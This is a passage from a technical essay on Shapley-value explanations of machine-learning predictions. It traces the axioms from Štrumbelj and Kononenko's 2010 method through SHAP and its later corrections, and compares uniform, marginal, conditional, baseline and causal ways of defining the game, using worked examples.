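Checking the signs of contributions against a known rule can reveal discrepancies. Kononenko and colleagues trained a decision tree on a rule that they give as A₁ > 0.5 or A₂ > 0.7 or A₃ > 0.5, and explained its prediction for a case with A₁ = 0.47, A₂ = 0.82 and A₃ = 0.53. They report negative contributions for A₁ and A₃. But 0.53 is above 0.5, so under this rule A₃ alone guarantees class 1, and its contribution would have to be positive. The rule is most likely misprinted, because the third condition for a closely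 related data set in the follow-up is A₃ < 0.4, which this case fails. Readers can't make the same check for the Zoo forest or for a patient, because there is no such rule to compare with.

### The breast cancer patient

In the 2010 paper's last example, a random forest predicted that a patient's breast cancer would probably not recur. The largest contribution came from her low number of positive lymph nodes, meaning nodes with cancer in them. The absence of invasion into the surrounding tissue and vessels also supported the prediction. The only significant contribution against it came from the high proportion of positive nodes among those removed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko add that oncologists found this type of explanation "very useful".

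Štrumbelj and Kononenko give no numbers for this and refer readers to their earlier work for details of the data. Robnik-Šikonja reports that in a separate study of breast cancer recurrence, oncologists found the explanations useful and agreed with the contributions. Their agreement is of some use to a hospital deciding whether to use a model, but it's weak evidence that the contributions are faithful to the forest. If the forest had learned something medically absurd, the oncologists would have disagreed with a faithful explanation and preferred an unfaithful one that happened to match the textbooks. Similarly, the explanation of the overfitted support vector machine is correct by Štrumbelj and Kononenko's standard, although no expert could find it plausible.

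Two of this patient's features, the number and the proportion of positive nodes, depend on each other, since someone with no positive nodes can't have a high proportion of them. The sampling program sets the two features separately, so it can run the forest on patients who could not exist. An oncologist who sees only the finished bar chart can't tell whether this happened.

### The experiment with students

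For the follow-up, Štrumbelj and Kononenko ran a controlled experiment with 122 computer science students to test whether contributions help people understand a model. Each student received two sets of cases, each with seven cases that showed the model's output and four that didn't. Students had eight minutes per set, with pencil and paper, to work out what the model does and predict the missing outputs. In the second set, the seven cases with outputs also came with contributions.

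In one of the two tasks, the output was the number of times a cricket chirps per minute. The inputs were the cricket's length, the humidity and the temperature, but only temperature mattered. In the other, the output was the percentage of insects killed by an insecticide. It depended on the type and amount of insecticide, but not on the third input, temperature.

In one version of the experiment, 56 first-year students did the same task twice, first without contributions and then with them. In the other, 52 first-years and 14 fourth-years with experience in data mining switched tasks in between. The authors ranked the students' errors, so a lower average rank means better predictions.

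| Version | Task | Students per group | Average rank without contributions | Average rank with contributions | p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task twice | Crickets | 28 | 36.00 | 20.00 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Same task twice | Insecticide | 28 | 29.50 | 26.50 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Switched, first-years | Crickets | 26 | 30.75 | 21.25 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Switched, first-years | Insecticide | 26 | 28.25 | 23.75 | 0.015 |
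| Switched, fourth-years | Crickets | 7 | 7.75 | 6.62 | 0.049 |
| Switched, fourth-years | Insecticide | 7 | 8.30 | 5.70 | 0.012 |

(The published table labels the first two rows as the version with switched tasks, but the group sizes fit the other one.)

Students did better with contributions in all six comparisons, but the p values probably overstate the strength of the evidence. With 28 pairs of results, the smallest p value the paired test can produce is about 7 × 10⁻⁹, so the p value in the first row must come from counting each student's four predictions as separate observations. Those predictions aren't independent, because a student who has misunderstood the model will tend to get several of them wrong.

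Practice is another possible cause. Students always saw the contributions with the second set, after spending eight minutes on a similar problem. Because the task changed, they could not have relied on remembering the first one, but they may have got better at this sort of puzzle. Štrumbelj and Kononenko thought this unlikely, given how simple the tasks were and how little time had passed. A group that did both sets without contributions would have shown whether practice helped.

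I would still expect most of the improvement to be real, because the contributions gave away so much.

In the cricket task, length and humidity each had a contribution of 0 in all seven solved cases, and temperature's contribution was the whole difference between the output and an average of 112 chirps. A student who saw this could ignore those two of the three columns. The first-years gained most on this task.

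The experiment therefore supports the claim that contributions can help people predict what a simple model will do. It isn't evidence for the Shapley value over other ways of calculating contributions, because no group received explanations from a rival method. In the cricket task, the output is a linear function of temperature, so ignoring one feature at a time produces exactly the same contributions as the Shapley value. The insecticide task involves some interaction, since type A contributes −31 in one case and −25 in another, so a comparison of the two methods would have been more interesting there.

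## How the axioms became a standard for judging explanation methods

Štrumbelj and Kononenko used the axioms to recommend their own method. They rejected older methods because of the (1 OR 1) problem, and never argued that every method has to satisfy the axioms. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee made that argument, first in a short note in 2016 and then in the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP.

### From properties to requirements

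Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, extended the method from Štrumbelj and Kononenko's follow-up article. They assumed efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in one model as in another, its contribution in the first model is at least as large. Young had proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets these three conditions. Apart from a one-line explanation of each condition, Lundberg and Lee argue only that breaking any of them "would lead to potentially confusing behavior".

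They were more interested in what the conditions imply for other methods, such as LIME. LIME switches features on and off, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple sum with one term per feature. The analyst has to decide how much each altered input counts in the fit, and LIME's designers had picked the weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee found weights that make the fit return the Shapley value. With M features, an input that keeps k of them gets the weight

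(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ].

With four features, the weight is 1/4 for every input that keeps one or three of them and 1/8 for every input that keeps two. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the sum to match the model exactly at those two points. On a decision tree with ten features, using LIME's usual weights instead reversed the direction of some effects.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, extended the argument to a whole class of methods, whose explanations have the form

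g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M.

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing, φ₀ is a base value, and φᵢ is the feature's contribution. They put six existing methods in this class. Three of them, including Štrumbelj and Kononenko's, already used Shapley values. The other three were LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, the last two of which trace a neural network's output back through its layers. The class is very broad because it includes any method that returns a base value and one number per feature.

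They then listed three desirable properties:

- Local accuracy. The base value plus the contributions equals the model's output for the case.
- Missingness. A feature that is missing from the case gets a contribution of 0.
- Consistency. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's contribution does not fall.

Their Theorem 1 states that, once the analyst has chosen how to treat missing features (SHAP uses an expected-value game), only the Shapley value has all three properties. They concluded that methods not based on Shapley values "violate local accuracy and/or consistency", and that the theorem is "a strong incentive" to move every method in the class to SHAP values.

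In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), Lundberg, Erion and Lee apply this test to the Saabas method for decision trees, which follows a case down the tree and credits each feature it meets with the change in the average output. The method has the first two properties but not consistency, and they call SHAP a "strict theoretical improvement" on it.

If each feature in a decision tree is credited with the change in average output after its test, a feature's contribution can fall even when the model depends on it more. Suppose a tree has two yes-or-no features, a and b, with all four combinations equally likely. It outputs 40 if both are "yes" and 0 otherwise, and it tests a first. For a case with two yeses, the average output rises from 10 to 20 after the test on a and then to 40 after the test on b, so a gets 10 and b gets 20. Now change the model so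 that it adds 8 whenever b is "yes", and let the new tree test b first. The average rises from 14 to 28 after the test on b and then to 48 after the test on a, so b gets 14 and a gets 20. The contribution of b has dropped from 20 to 14, although the model depends on b more than before. The Shapley value of b rises from 15 to 19, while that of a stays at 15.

### How the properties match the 2010 axioms

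| 2010 axiom | 2016 note | 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Efficiency | Local accuracy |
| Symmetry | Symmetry | Omitted as redundant |
| Dummy | Follows from the three conditions | Does not follow from the three properties |
| Additivity | Monotonicity instead | Consistency instead |

Local accuracy is efficiency with the base value moved to the other side of the equation. Consistency is monotonicity under a new name. It improves on the 2010 argument because the two trees make it fairly clear why an explanation should be consistent, while Štrumbelj and Kononenko never explained why one should be additive.

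Consistency, like additivity, rules out splitting the total equally among all features except null players. In the example, feature a would get 15 for the first tree and 17 for the second under this split, although it adds the same amount to any given coalition in both trees. Consistency requires the two contributions to be equal, because the feature doesn't add more in either tree than in the other.

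Lundberg and Lee's missingness property concerns features that are absent from the case, such as a word that does not occur in the text. If every passenger in a table has a sex, an age and a ticket class, nothing is missing and the property has no effect. All six methods in their class already satisfied it. Missingness is easy to mistake for the dummy axiom, which gives 0 to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022), for example, lists that condition under "missingness".

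The dummy axiom follows from efficiency, symmetry and consistency together. In a model whose output never changes, all features are interchangeable and their contributions sum to 0, so each gets 0. A feature that never affects the output of some other model adds 0 to every subset of features, just as it would in the constant model, so by consistency it also gets 0.

Without symmetry, the argument fails at the first step. Suppose that, for every model, the first feature's contribution is its Shapley value plus 1 and the second's is its Shapley value minus 1 whenever both are present. The total is still correct, missing features still get 0, and consistency still holds because the shift is the same for every model. But if the first feature never affects the output, it now gets a contribution of 1, when Štrumbelj and Kononenko's dummy axiom requires 0. So the three properties of 2017 do not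 guarantee the dummy axiom, and Theorem 1 is false as stated.

### The 2025 corrections

Lundberg and Lee dropped symmetry because they thought consistency implied it, and they gave a short proof of this in their supplement. Van Batenburg found that the proof is mistaken because one step swaps two features, which is valid only if symmetry already holds.

The thesis also gives a counterexample, a rule that assigns each feature its marginal contribution when features are added in one fixed order. This rule has all three properties but breaks symmetry. If the model's output is 0 with no features, 1 with either of two features alone and 3 with both, the first feature in the order gets 1 and the second gets 2, although they are interchangeable.

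People use methods of this kind, such as the break-down plot, which Biecek and Burzykowski describe in their textbook *Explanatory Model Analysis*. In the chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, they draw the plot in different orders for an eight-year-old boy travelling first class on the Titanic. The contributions of his fare and his class change sign depending on the order. If an analyst fixed one order in advance, the method could pass all three of the 2017 tests even though the analyst's choice of order determined the signs.

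Putting symmetry back takes some care, because the supplement does not specify which features the condition covers. Van Batenburg reads it as including missing features, to match the wording of consistency, and proves that no method can then satisfy symmetry, local accuracy and missingness together. Suppose a model has two features, the first present and the second missing. Its output is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either alone and 2 with both. By missingness, the second feature gets a contribution of 0. The two features are interchangeable, so by symmetry the first also gets 0. But the output for this case is 1 and the base value is 0, so local accuracy requires the contributions to add up to 1.

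This contradiction does not arise if symmetry covers only the features present, so the fault is more in the wording than in the idea. The thesis fixes it by restricting both symmetry and consistency to features that are present, and then proves that these two conditions, with local accuracy and missingness, single out the Shapley value. The proof turns each model into a game and each game into a model, so that Young's theorem applies.

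Van Batenburg also corrects the formula in Theorem 1, which is wrong when features are missing. In an example where one of three features is missing, the total to divide is 2, but the printed formula gives the other two features only 1/2 each. The proof about LIME's weights also has a gap. Lundberg and Lee let the weights for the empty and full inputs grow without limit, and assume that the best fits approach the best fit for infinite weights. Van Batenburg avoids this assumption by requiring an exact match at those two inputs from the start.

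This changes the claim about other methods, but not the contributions that SHAP is meant to estimate. A method that assigns contributions other than the Shapley values must violate at least one of four conditions, and that condition may be symmetry, which was already among the 2010 axioms.

### The case for having a standard

Lundberg and Lee tested their conclusion on people recruited online. In one story, a sickness score was 5 for someone with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for someone with both, and 0 for someone with neither. Thirty people divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. In the other story, three men together won $1 for each question the best scorer among them answered correctly. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and 52 people divided the $5 among the men. In both stories, the most common answer agreed much better with SHAP than with the rival methods.

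The sickness story is weak evidence for the Shapley value, because any rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry assigns 1 to each symptom. The prize story is a better test, because the Shapley value gives the men $3, $2 and $0, while an equal split between the two who scored would give them $2.50 each. But the Shapley value was designed for problems like sharing out a prize, and people who accept it there may want something else from an explanation of a medical prediction.

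The stronger argument for the axioms is that most models have no independent measure of how large a contribution should be. Without agreed requirements, people tend to prefer whichever method produces the chart they expected. Requirements stated in advance make that harder. They also give a reason for settings that would otherwise be arbitrary, like LIME's weights, and expose specific faults, like the one in the Saabas method.

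The axioms also show a mistake in the 2017 paper. For a linear model with constant b, the paper gives b as the base value and wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]) as each contribution. If f(x) = 2x + 3 and x is 1 on average, the output at x = 4 is 11, but the base value and the contribution add up to 3 + 6 = 9. Local accuracy requires the sum to equal the output, so the base value must be 5, the average output.

Local accuracy also makes contributions easier to compare across models, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko had said of efficiency. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee local accuracy.

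Lundberg and Lee's requirements predate the methods that people have since judged by them, but not the Shapley value. Young's theorem was already three decades old, so when they chose the requirements, they knew which method would satisfy them. If only one method can satisfy the requirements, choosing them amounts to choosing the method. Each requirement therefore needs its own defence, and there is a good one for consistency.

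### The standard in use

*Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits the idea to the 2010 paper and dates its wide adoption to the 2017 paper and the SHAP software. The chapter lists the 2010 axioms as four properties: symmetry, dummy, additivity and local accuracy (the newer name for efficiency). Biecek and Burzykowski count these properties as a strength of the method but warn that the contributions can mislead when the model is not additive.

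Research papers often cite the properties as a reason for choosing SHAP. *Measuring Unfairness through Game-Theoretic Interpretability* (2019), which intended its explanations to help people assess whether a prediction was fair, cites the "advantage of ensuring three important properties". *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* restates the three properties and the uniqueness theorem without symmetry. It came out in October 2025, the same month as van Batenburg's thesis, so the uncorrected version was still circulating eight years later.

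The method has also spread beyond computer science. In *On the interpretability of neural network decoders*, Bödeker, Kusters and Müller (2025) studied a neural network that corrects errors in a quantum computer. They present the Shapley value as the solution to assigning credit fairly, and use a version of SHAP to score each measurement the network receives. They knew from the circuit's design which pairs of measurements signal an especially damaging kind of error. At about the time the network learned to correct any single fault, the scores within those pairs became more strongly correlated than the scores within other pairs.

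This is a better independent check than any in the 2010 paper, but it supports the usefulness of the scores more than it supports the axioms. The software treats parts of the network as linear to save time, so the scores only approximate Shapley values, and the uniqueness theorem does not strictly apply to them.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, quote a count of more than 34,000 citations for the 2017 paper by May 2025. Van Batenburg's thesis, dated five months later, gives a lower Google Scholar count of over 29,000, so the exact number is uncertain. Létoffé and colleagues reply that "rigor cannot be established by popularity". They are right, and the citations are not good evidence that users accept the axioms either. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had offered the same guarantees seven years before the 2017 paper, but without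 fast software that anyone could install. Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, in a passage that Létoffé and colleagues quote, attribute SHAP's wide use to its "demonstrated effectiveness" and the discoveries that scientists have made with it, and do not mention the axioms.

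## The view that the axioms fix the division but not the game

Shapley's theorem singles out one division for a given game v, but an analyst can build many games from the same model and the same case. Each game has its own Shapley value, which satisfies all four axioms. This is why Sundararajan and Najmi object when people cite the theorem as a reason to trust a particular set of contributions. "There are two functions at work here", they write: the model f, which people want to explain, and the function v, which the axioms are about.

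Štrumbelj and Kononenko never claimed that the axioms determine their game. But their guarantee is about the classifier, so it depends on both the axioms and how well Δ represents the classifier.

### Four ways to ignore a feature

Most of the games in this dispute keep the features in S at their actual values and fill in the others from somewhere else. They then subtract the output with every feature filled in, so that the empty coalition is worth 0. They differ in where the missing values come from:

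- Uniform averaging. Every combination of values for the missing features counts equally. This is the 2010 game.
- Marginal averaging. The missing values come from random rows of the data, whatever those rows contain for the features in S: v(S) = E[f(x on S, X elsewhere)] − E[f(X)].
- Conditional averaging. The missing values come only from rows that agree with the case on S: v(S) = E[f(X) | X = x on S] − E[f(X)].
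- A fixed baseline. The missing values come from one chosen input r: v(S) = f(x on S, r elsewhere) − f(r).

When the Titanic passenger's sex and class are known but her age is not, uniform averaging gives "adult" and "child" equal weight. Marginal averaging weights them by their frequency among everyone on board, and conditional averaging by their frequency among women and girls in third class. Using an adult man in the crew as the baseline sets her age to "adult".

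Another game draws each missing feature separately from its own distribution. A more recent proposal drops averages and gives a coalition a value of 1 if its feature values guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't.

Sundararajan and Najmi prove that marginal and conditional averaging agree when the features are independent. Štrumbelj and Kononenko assumed that every combination of values is equally likely, which makes the features independent, so both methods also agree with uniform averaging. They could therefore describe Δ(S) as the expected prediction when only some values are known, which sounds like conditional averaging, and calculate it by uniform averaging without contradiction. The choice of averaging method became a problem once people used the distribution of real data, where features depend on each other.

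### The copied feature

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the simplest case in which the games produce different divisions. A model has two binary features, x₁ and x₂. It outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) are equally common. For the input (1,1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so there is 1/2 to divide between the two features.

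| Known values | Worth under conditional averaging | Worth under uniform averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Contributions of x₁ and x₂** | **1/4 and 1/4** | **1/2 and 0** |

Under conditional averaging, if x₂ is 1 then x₁ is also 1, so x₂ is worth as much as x₁. Under uniform averaging, knowing x₂ gives no information about x₁. Marginal averaging gives the same answer as uniform averaging here because x₁ is 1 in half the rows.

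The axioms uniquely determine the contributions in both columns. In the conditional game, the two players are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 1/4. In the uniform game, x₂ is a null player, so it gets 0 by the dummy axiom, and x₁ gets the whole 1/2 by efficiency.

Conditional averaging would also give 1/4 each if the model output x₂, or the product x₁x₂, because these models agree with the first one on every input that occurs. Uniform averaging distinguishes these models, giving contributions of 0 and 1/2 for the model that outputs x₂ and 3/8 each for the product. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's follow-up experiment with copied features relied on this distinction, because conditional averaging would have given each feature and its exact copy equal contributions for both the neural network and the trees.

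### Unused features and null players

A feature is unused if changing it alone never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features have. A null player is a feature that never changes v. In the copied-feature example, x₂ is unused, but it's a null player only under uniform or marginal averaging.

In these two games, as in the 2010 sampling procedure, what a feature adds to a coalition is the average change in the output when only that feature changes. If the model doesn't use the feature, each of these changes is 0. The same is true with a fixed baseline. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) prove this whenever the inputs that supply the missing values come from the same distribution for every coalition. Conditional averaging doesn't meet this requirement, because the distribution changes whenever a new value becomes known.

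Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) say that a feature with no influence gets a contribution of 0. This is true in their own game if "no influence" means that the model doesn't use the feature. But the dummy axiom alone doesn't guarantee it, because the axiom also holds in the conditional game, where an unused feature can get 1/4. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) describes the axiom as a guarantee that a feature "completely disconnected from the model's output" gets 0, which is true only in some games.

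Symmetry raises a similar problem. Merrick and Taly imagine a moving company that scores applicants on two features, whether they are male and whether they are good at lifting. One model recommends every man, and the other recommends only men who lift well. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and the remaining 10% are women who don't. Both models give a score of 1 to the applicant being explained, a man who lifts well.

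| Game | Model that uses only sex: sex, lifting | Model that requires both: sex, lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional averaging | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |
| Marginal averaging | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.45 |
| Each missing feature drawn separately | 0.10, 0 | 0.075, 0.475 |
| Uniform averaging | 0.50, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |

Conditional averaging gives half the credit to lifting, which hides the first model's discrimination. In the second model the two features play identical roles, but only uniform averaging gives them equal contributions. The 2010 game therefore works best for both models, at least for someone who wants the axioms to describe the model.

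Janzing and colleagues don't think unequal contributions for interchangeable features are a fault. If 90% of applicants are men, being a man does little to explain why this applicant scored above average, while lifting well is less common and explains more. This division explains well why the applicant's score differs from the average applicant's, but it doesn't show whether the model treats the two features alike.

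A feature that the model uses can still be a null player. Suppose a model outputs x₁, which can be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the case being explained has x₁ = 1/2. Under uniform averaging, x₁ gets 0 because its value is exactly average, even though the model uses no other feature. With a fixed baseline, any feature that already has its baseline value gets 0. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using this deliberately when explaining a refused loan, by choosing a baseline with the applicant's own age so that all the credit goes to features the applicant could change.

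Conditional averaging also makes the explanation depend on which unused features the analyst lists. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. When they added body mass index to the list of players, it received credit even though the model did not use it, and the other four features became relatively less important.

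The same effect explains an example that Sundararajan and Najmi present as a failure of additivity. In their data, x is almost always 1 and y is 1 or 2, but both are 5 in the rare case being explained. y gets 22.5 from a model y² when it is the only player, and it plays no part in a model that outputs x when x is the only player. Yet conditional averaging gives y only 13.25 in the sum of the two models. Additivity, however, compares games with the same players. Listing the unused feature as a player in each of the first two games changes y's contributions to 11.25 and 2, which add up to 13.25.

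Conditional averages are also hard to estimate from data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The records had ten features and the model used only three, but conditional averaging gave credit to the other seven too. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical contributions. The noise made every value unique, so any single value identified the patient's row, and whichever feature was added first received the whole total. Treating nearby values as equal reduces the problem but requires deciding what counts as nearby.

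### The baselines for (1 OR 1)

Fixed baselines never give credit to unused features, but they move the choice to the baseline. For (1 OR 1) the possible baselines give:

| Baseline | Baseline result | Contribution of each input |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1/2 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 |

With baseline (0,0), whichever 1 is added first raises the result from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so the two share the credit. With baseline (1,1), the case and the baseline are the same, so there is nothing to explain.

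All four rows satisfy the axioms. Three of them assign 0 to both inputs, the answer that Štrumbelj and Kononenko called incorrect when older methods produced it. The axioms alone therefore can't rule out the mistake that motivated the 2010 paper. Uniform averaging avoids this mistake because it includes a baseline where the result is 0.

The average of the last column is 1/8, which matches the 2010 answer. Merrick and Taly show that the two must agree. Under uniform averaging, the worth of a coalition is the average of its worths over all baselines, so by additivity the contributions are averages too. Marginal averaging works the same way, with baselines drawn from the data. This gives additivity a meaning for explanations that it lacks in the 2010 paper, because each contribution is now the average result of many comparisons between the case and one other input.

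Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour and found that the hour of the day had an average contribution of only 3. But in over 60% of the individual comparisons, it had the largest contribution of any feature. Its contribution was strongly positive in comparisons with some hours and strongly negative in comparisons with others, so these values largely cancelled in the average.

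They recommend choosing comparisons to suit the question. In their example, a model rejected a high-income borrower with a default risk of 0.28. Compared with all applicants, the borrower's credit score, income and ratio of debt to income each contributed about 0. Compared only with accepted applicants, these features contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts contributed most in both comparisons, but the second comparison is more relevant to someone who wants to know why others got a loan.

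Sundararajan and Najmi try to connect v to f by stating axioms for the model itself. They prove that, for a given baseline, the Shapley value of the baseline game is the only method that meets these axioms. Some technical conditions aside, the method must be linear in the model, give 0 to unused features, and give equal contributions to interchangeable features with equal values. Changing a feature's units must not change the contributions. If the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its contribution.

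This is an improvement, because a reader can judge the conditions without knowing game theory. But these conditions don't determine the baseline, and replacing the last one with a condition about proportional shares leads to a different method, integrated gradients. That method adds up the model's rate of change along a straight line from the baseline to the case. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³ with baseline (0,0) and case (5,1), the Shapley value gives 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs.

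### Inputs that never occur

Uniform averaging treats unused features correctly because it varies the features independently, but this also means running the model on inputs that may be impossible. In the copied-feature example, half of the inputs it uses, (0,1) and (1,0), never occur in the data.

This does no harm for a model that outputs x₁, but training data doesn't determine what a model outputs on such inputs. Two models, such as x₁ and x₁x₂, can make identical predictions for every real case and still get different contributions. Someone who cares only about cases like those in the data may regard the difference in contributions as noise. But if x₂ stopped matching x₁, the two models would give different predictions, and conditional averaging would not have revealed this difference beforehand.

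Uniform averaging also gives rare values too much weight. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction that a well-educated person was unlikely to earn more than $50,000 a year. Uniform averaging assigned a contribution of −0.79 to the person's capital gain of zero, far larger than any other feature's. Over 90% of the people in the data had no capital gains. A value drawn uniformly from the range is almost never exactly zero, so the method compared this person almost entirely with people who had capital gains, which raised the average prediction to 0.82. Under marginal averaging, the average prediction was 0.24, capital gain contributed −0.03, and marital status contributed most, at −0.10.

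Štrumbelj and Kononenko chose uniform averaging to avoid assumptions about which values matter. This example shows that equal weights are also an assumption, and sometimes a poor one. Marginal averaging corrects the weights but still combines values that don't occur together. Conditional averaging avoids such combinations but can credit features the model doesn't use.

### Intervening on the model or on the world

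Janzing and colleagues use ideas from the theory of causation to argue for marginal averaging. Observing a feature's value can tell you about other features, but setting that value doesn't change the others unless the feature causes them. Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) to distinguish setting a value from observing it. Conditional averaging treats the value as observed. They argue for treating it as set, as marginal averaging does, because an input's effect on a program's output is what happens to the output when you set the input.

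They separate a person's real characteristics from the numbers someone types into the program. A person's age and income may be related in all sorts of ways, but you can type in one number and leave the others alone. Setting the inputs in S and leaving the rest with their usual distribution gives

E[f(X) | do(X = x on S)] = E[f(x on S, X elsewhere)],

which is marginal averaging. No theory of how age affects income is necessary, because the program's inputs cause its output and nothing else is at issue. "Interventional" has therefore become another name for marginal averaging. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation. According to Janzing and colleagues, the approximation was the right definition all along, and attempts to improve it were making SHAP worse.

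The argument supports changing one input without changing the others, as the 2010 method does. It doesn't support equal weights, because it leaves the remaining inputs with their natural distribution.

The experiments in the same paper add little to its argument. Janzing and colleagues tested both kinds of averaging on linear models and took αᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) as the correct contribution, where αᵢ is the feature's coefficient. Marginal averaging came closer, as expected, because its exact result for a linear model is that formula. Someone who prefers conditional averaging would not accept the formula as the correct contribution.

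Other researchers think the interventions should take place in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) objects that changing one feature may cause another to change, and divides a feature's total effect into a direct part and an indirect part through other features. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Marginal averaging ignores the fact that more education leads to more seniority. Conditional averaging includes that effect, but it also lets education change the distribution of age, even though education does not affect a person's age.

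Their game gives coalition S the expected outcome when someone sets the real variables in S to their actual values and the variables they affect change accordingly. In the copied-feature example, the contributions then depend on which feature causes the other. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ does not change x₁, and the contributions are 1/2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, and the contributions are 1/4 each.

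This is a better game for an employee deciding whether to study for a degree. However, the analyst needs to know the causal relations among the features, and for most datasets nobody knows them. Parafita and colleagues make the calculation more practical by training a single causal model for all coalitions, but they still assume that the diagram of causes is correct. The diagram is unnecessary for checking what a program does with its inputs.

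### Choosing a game and naming it

Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, argue that the right choice of game depends on the application. They tested this on loan data and gene data.

For the loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by contribution. They then replaced up to ten features, in ranked order, with their average values. Following the ranking from marginal averaging reduced the predicted log odds of default much more than following the other ranking. This is expected, because the log odds are a sum with one term per feature, and setting a feature to its average changes them by exactly that feature's marginal contribution. But the test does show that the other ranking can lead an applicant to work on a feature that the model doesn't use.

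In the gene example, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response to a drug that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a model with lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a group of similar ones and drop the rest. Conditional averaging recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes that resembled the chosen ones. Here an unused gene deserves credit, since the biologist wants to understand the disease rather than this particular model. But Chen and colleagues also point out that another technique, elastic net, spreads the weight over similar genes within the model. It is arguably cleaner to train a model suited to the biological question than to explain a model as if it used genes it had dropped.

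The analyst must also decide which output to explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) examines whether contributions to a model's log odds, its probability and its final decision agree. They can differ, even in a simple model. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.1 + 0.3x₁ + 0.5x₂ for two binary features, and the decision is "yes" when this probability is above 0.5. For the case (1,1), uniform averaging gives contributions of 0.15 and 0.25 to the probability. But the decision is "yes" exactly when x₂ = 1, so the contributions to the decision are 0 and 1/2. The first feature affects the probability but is a null player in the game for the decision. The 2010 definition of a classifier allows the score to be either a probability or a 0/1 decision.

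Recent papers disagree about which game is the usual choice. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) says that marginal averaging has become dominant and that the most commonly used software relies on it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, says that conditional averaging "has become standard" and leaves marginal averaging aside. A reader who knows only that a study used Shapley values therefore can't tell whether a feature the model doesn't use could have received credit.

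Some authors now state exactly which game they use. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), which presents a faster algorithm for certain models, defines its game as an average over a stated background dataset. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) defines its game with the do-operator, names two alternatives, the conditional game and one specific to trees, and states which games its results cover.

Sarpong and Commey call the characteristic function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley explanations, and propose a ten-item checklist to make reporting such choices routine. In their view, a result that changes with the baseline is a problem only if the researchers hide the baseline or present the result as the only correct one. That is a little too generous, because a study could openly report that it used uniform averaging for the capital-gains example, and the explanation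 would still be a poor answer to why this person's predicted chance of a high income was so low.

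## The view that the axioms are the wrong demands on an explanation

Once the game is agreed on, the axioms determine the contributions. But Shapley chose his axioms for valuing a player's position in a game, and an explanation may serve a different purpose. A prediction doesn't have to be divided among features the way a jointly earned payoff has to be divided among players, and a user may be better served by contributions that don't sum to a fixed total.

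Many of the critics write about a feature's importance across a whole data set, usually meaning how much the feature improves the model's accuracy. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote about single predictions, so some of these objections have to be restated for that case, and a few no longer hold when they are.

### Efficiency

Here are two models with two yes-or-no features. The last row gives the contributions for the input (1,1) under uniform averaging.

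| Input | x₁ AND x₂ | 0.75(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) or (0,1) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0,0) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Contributions at (1,1) | 3/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 3/8 |

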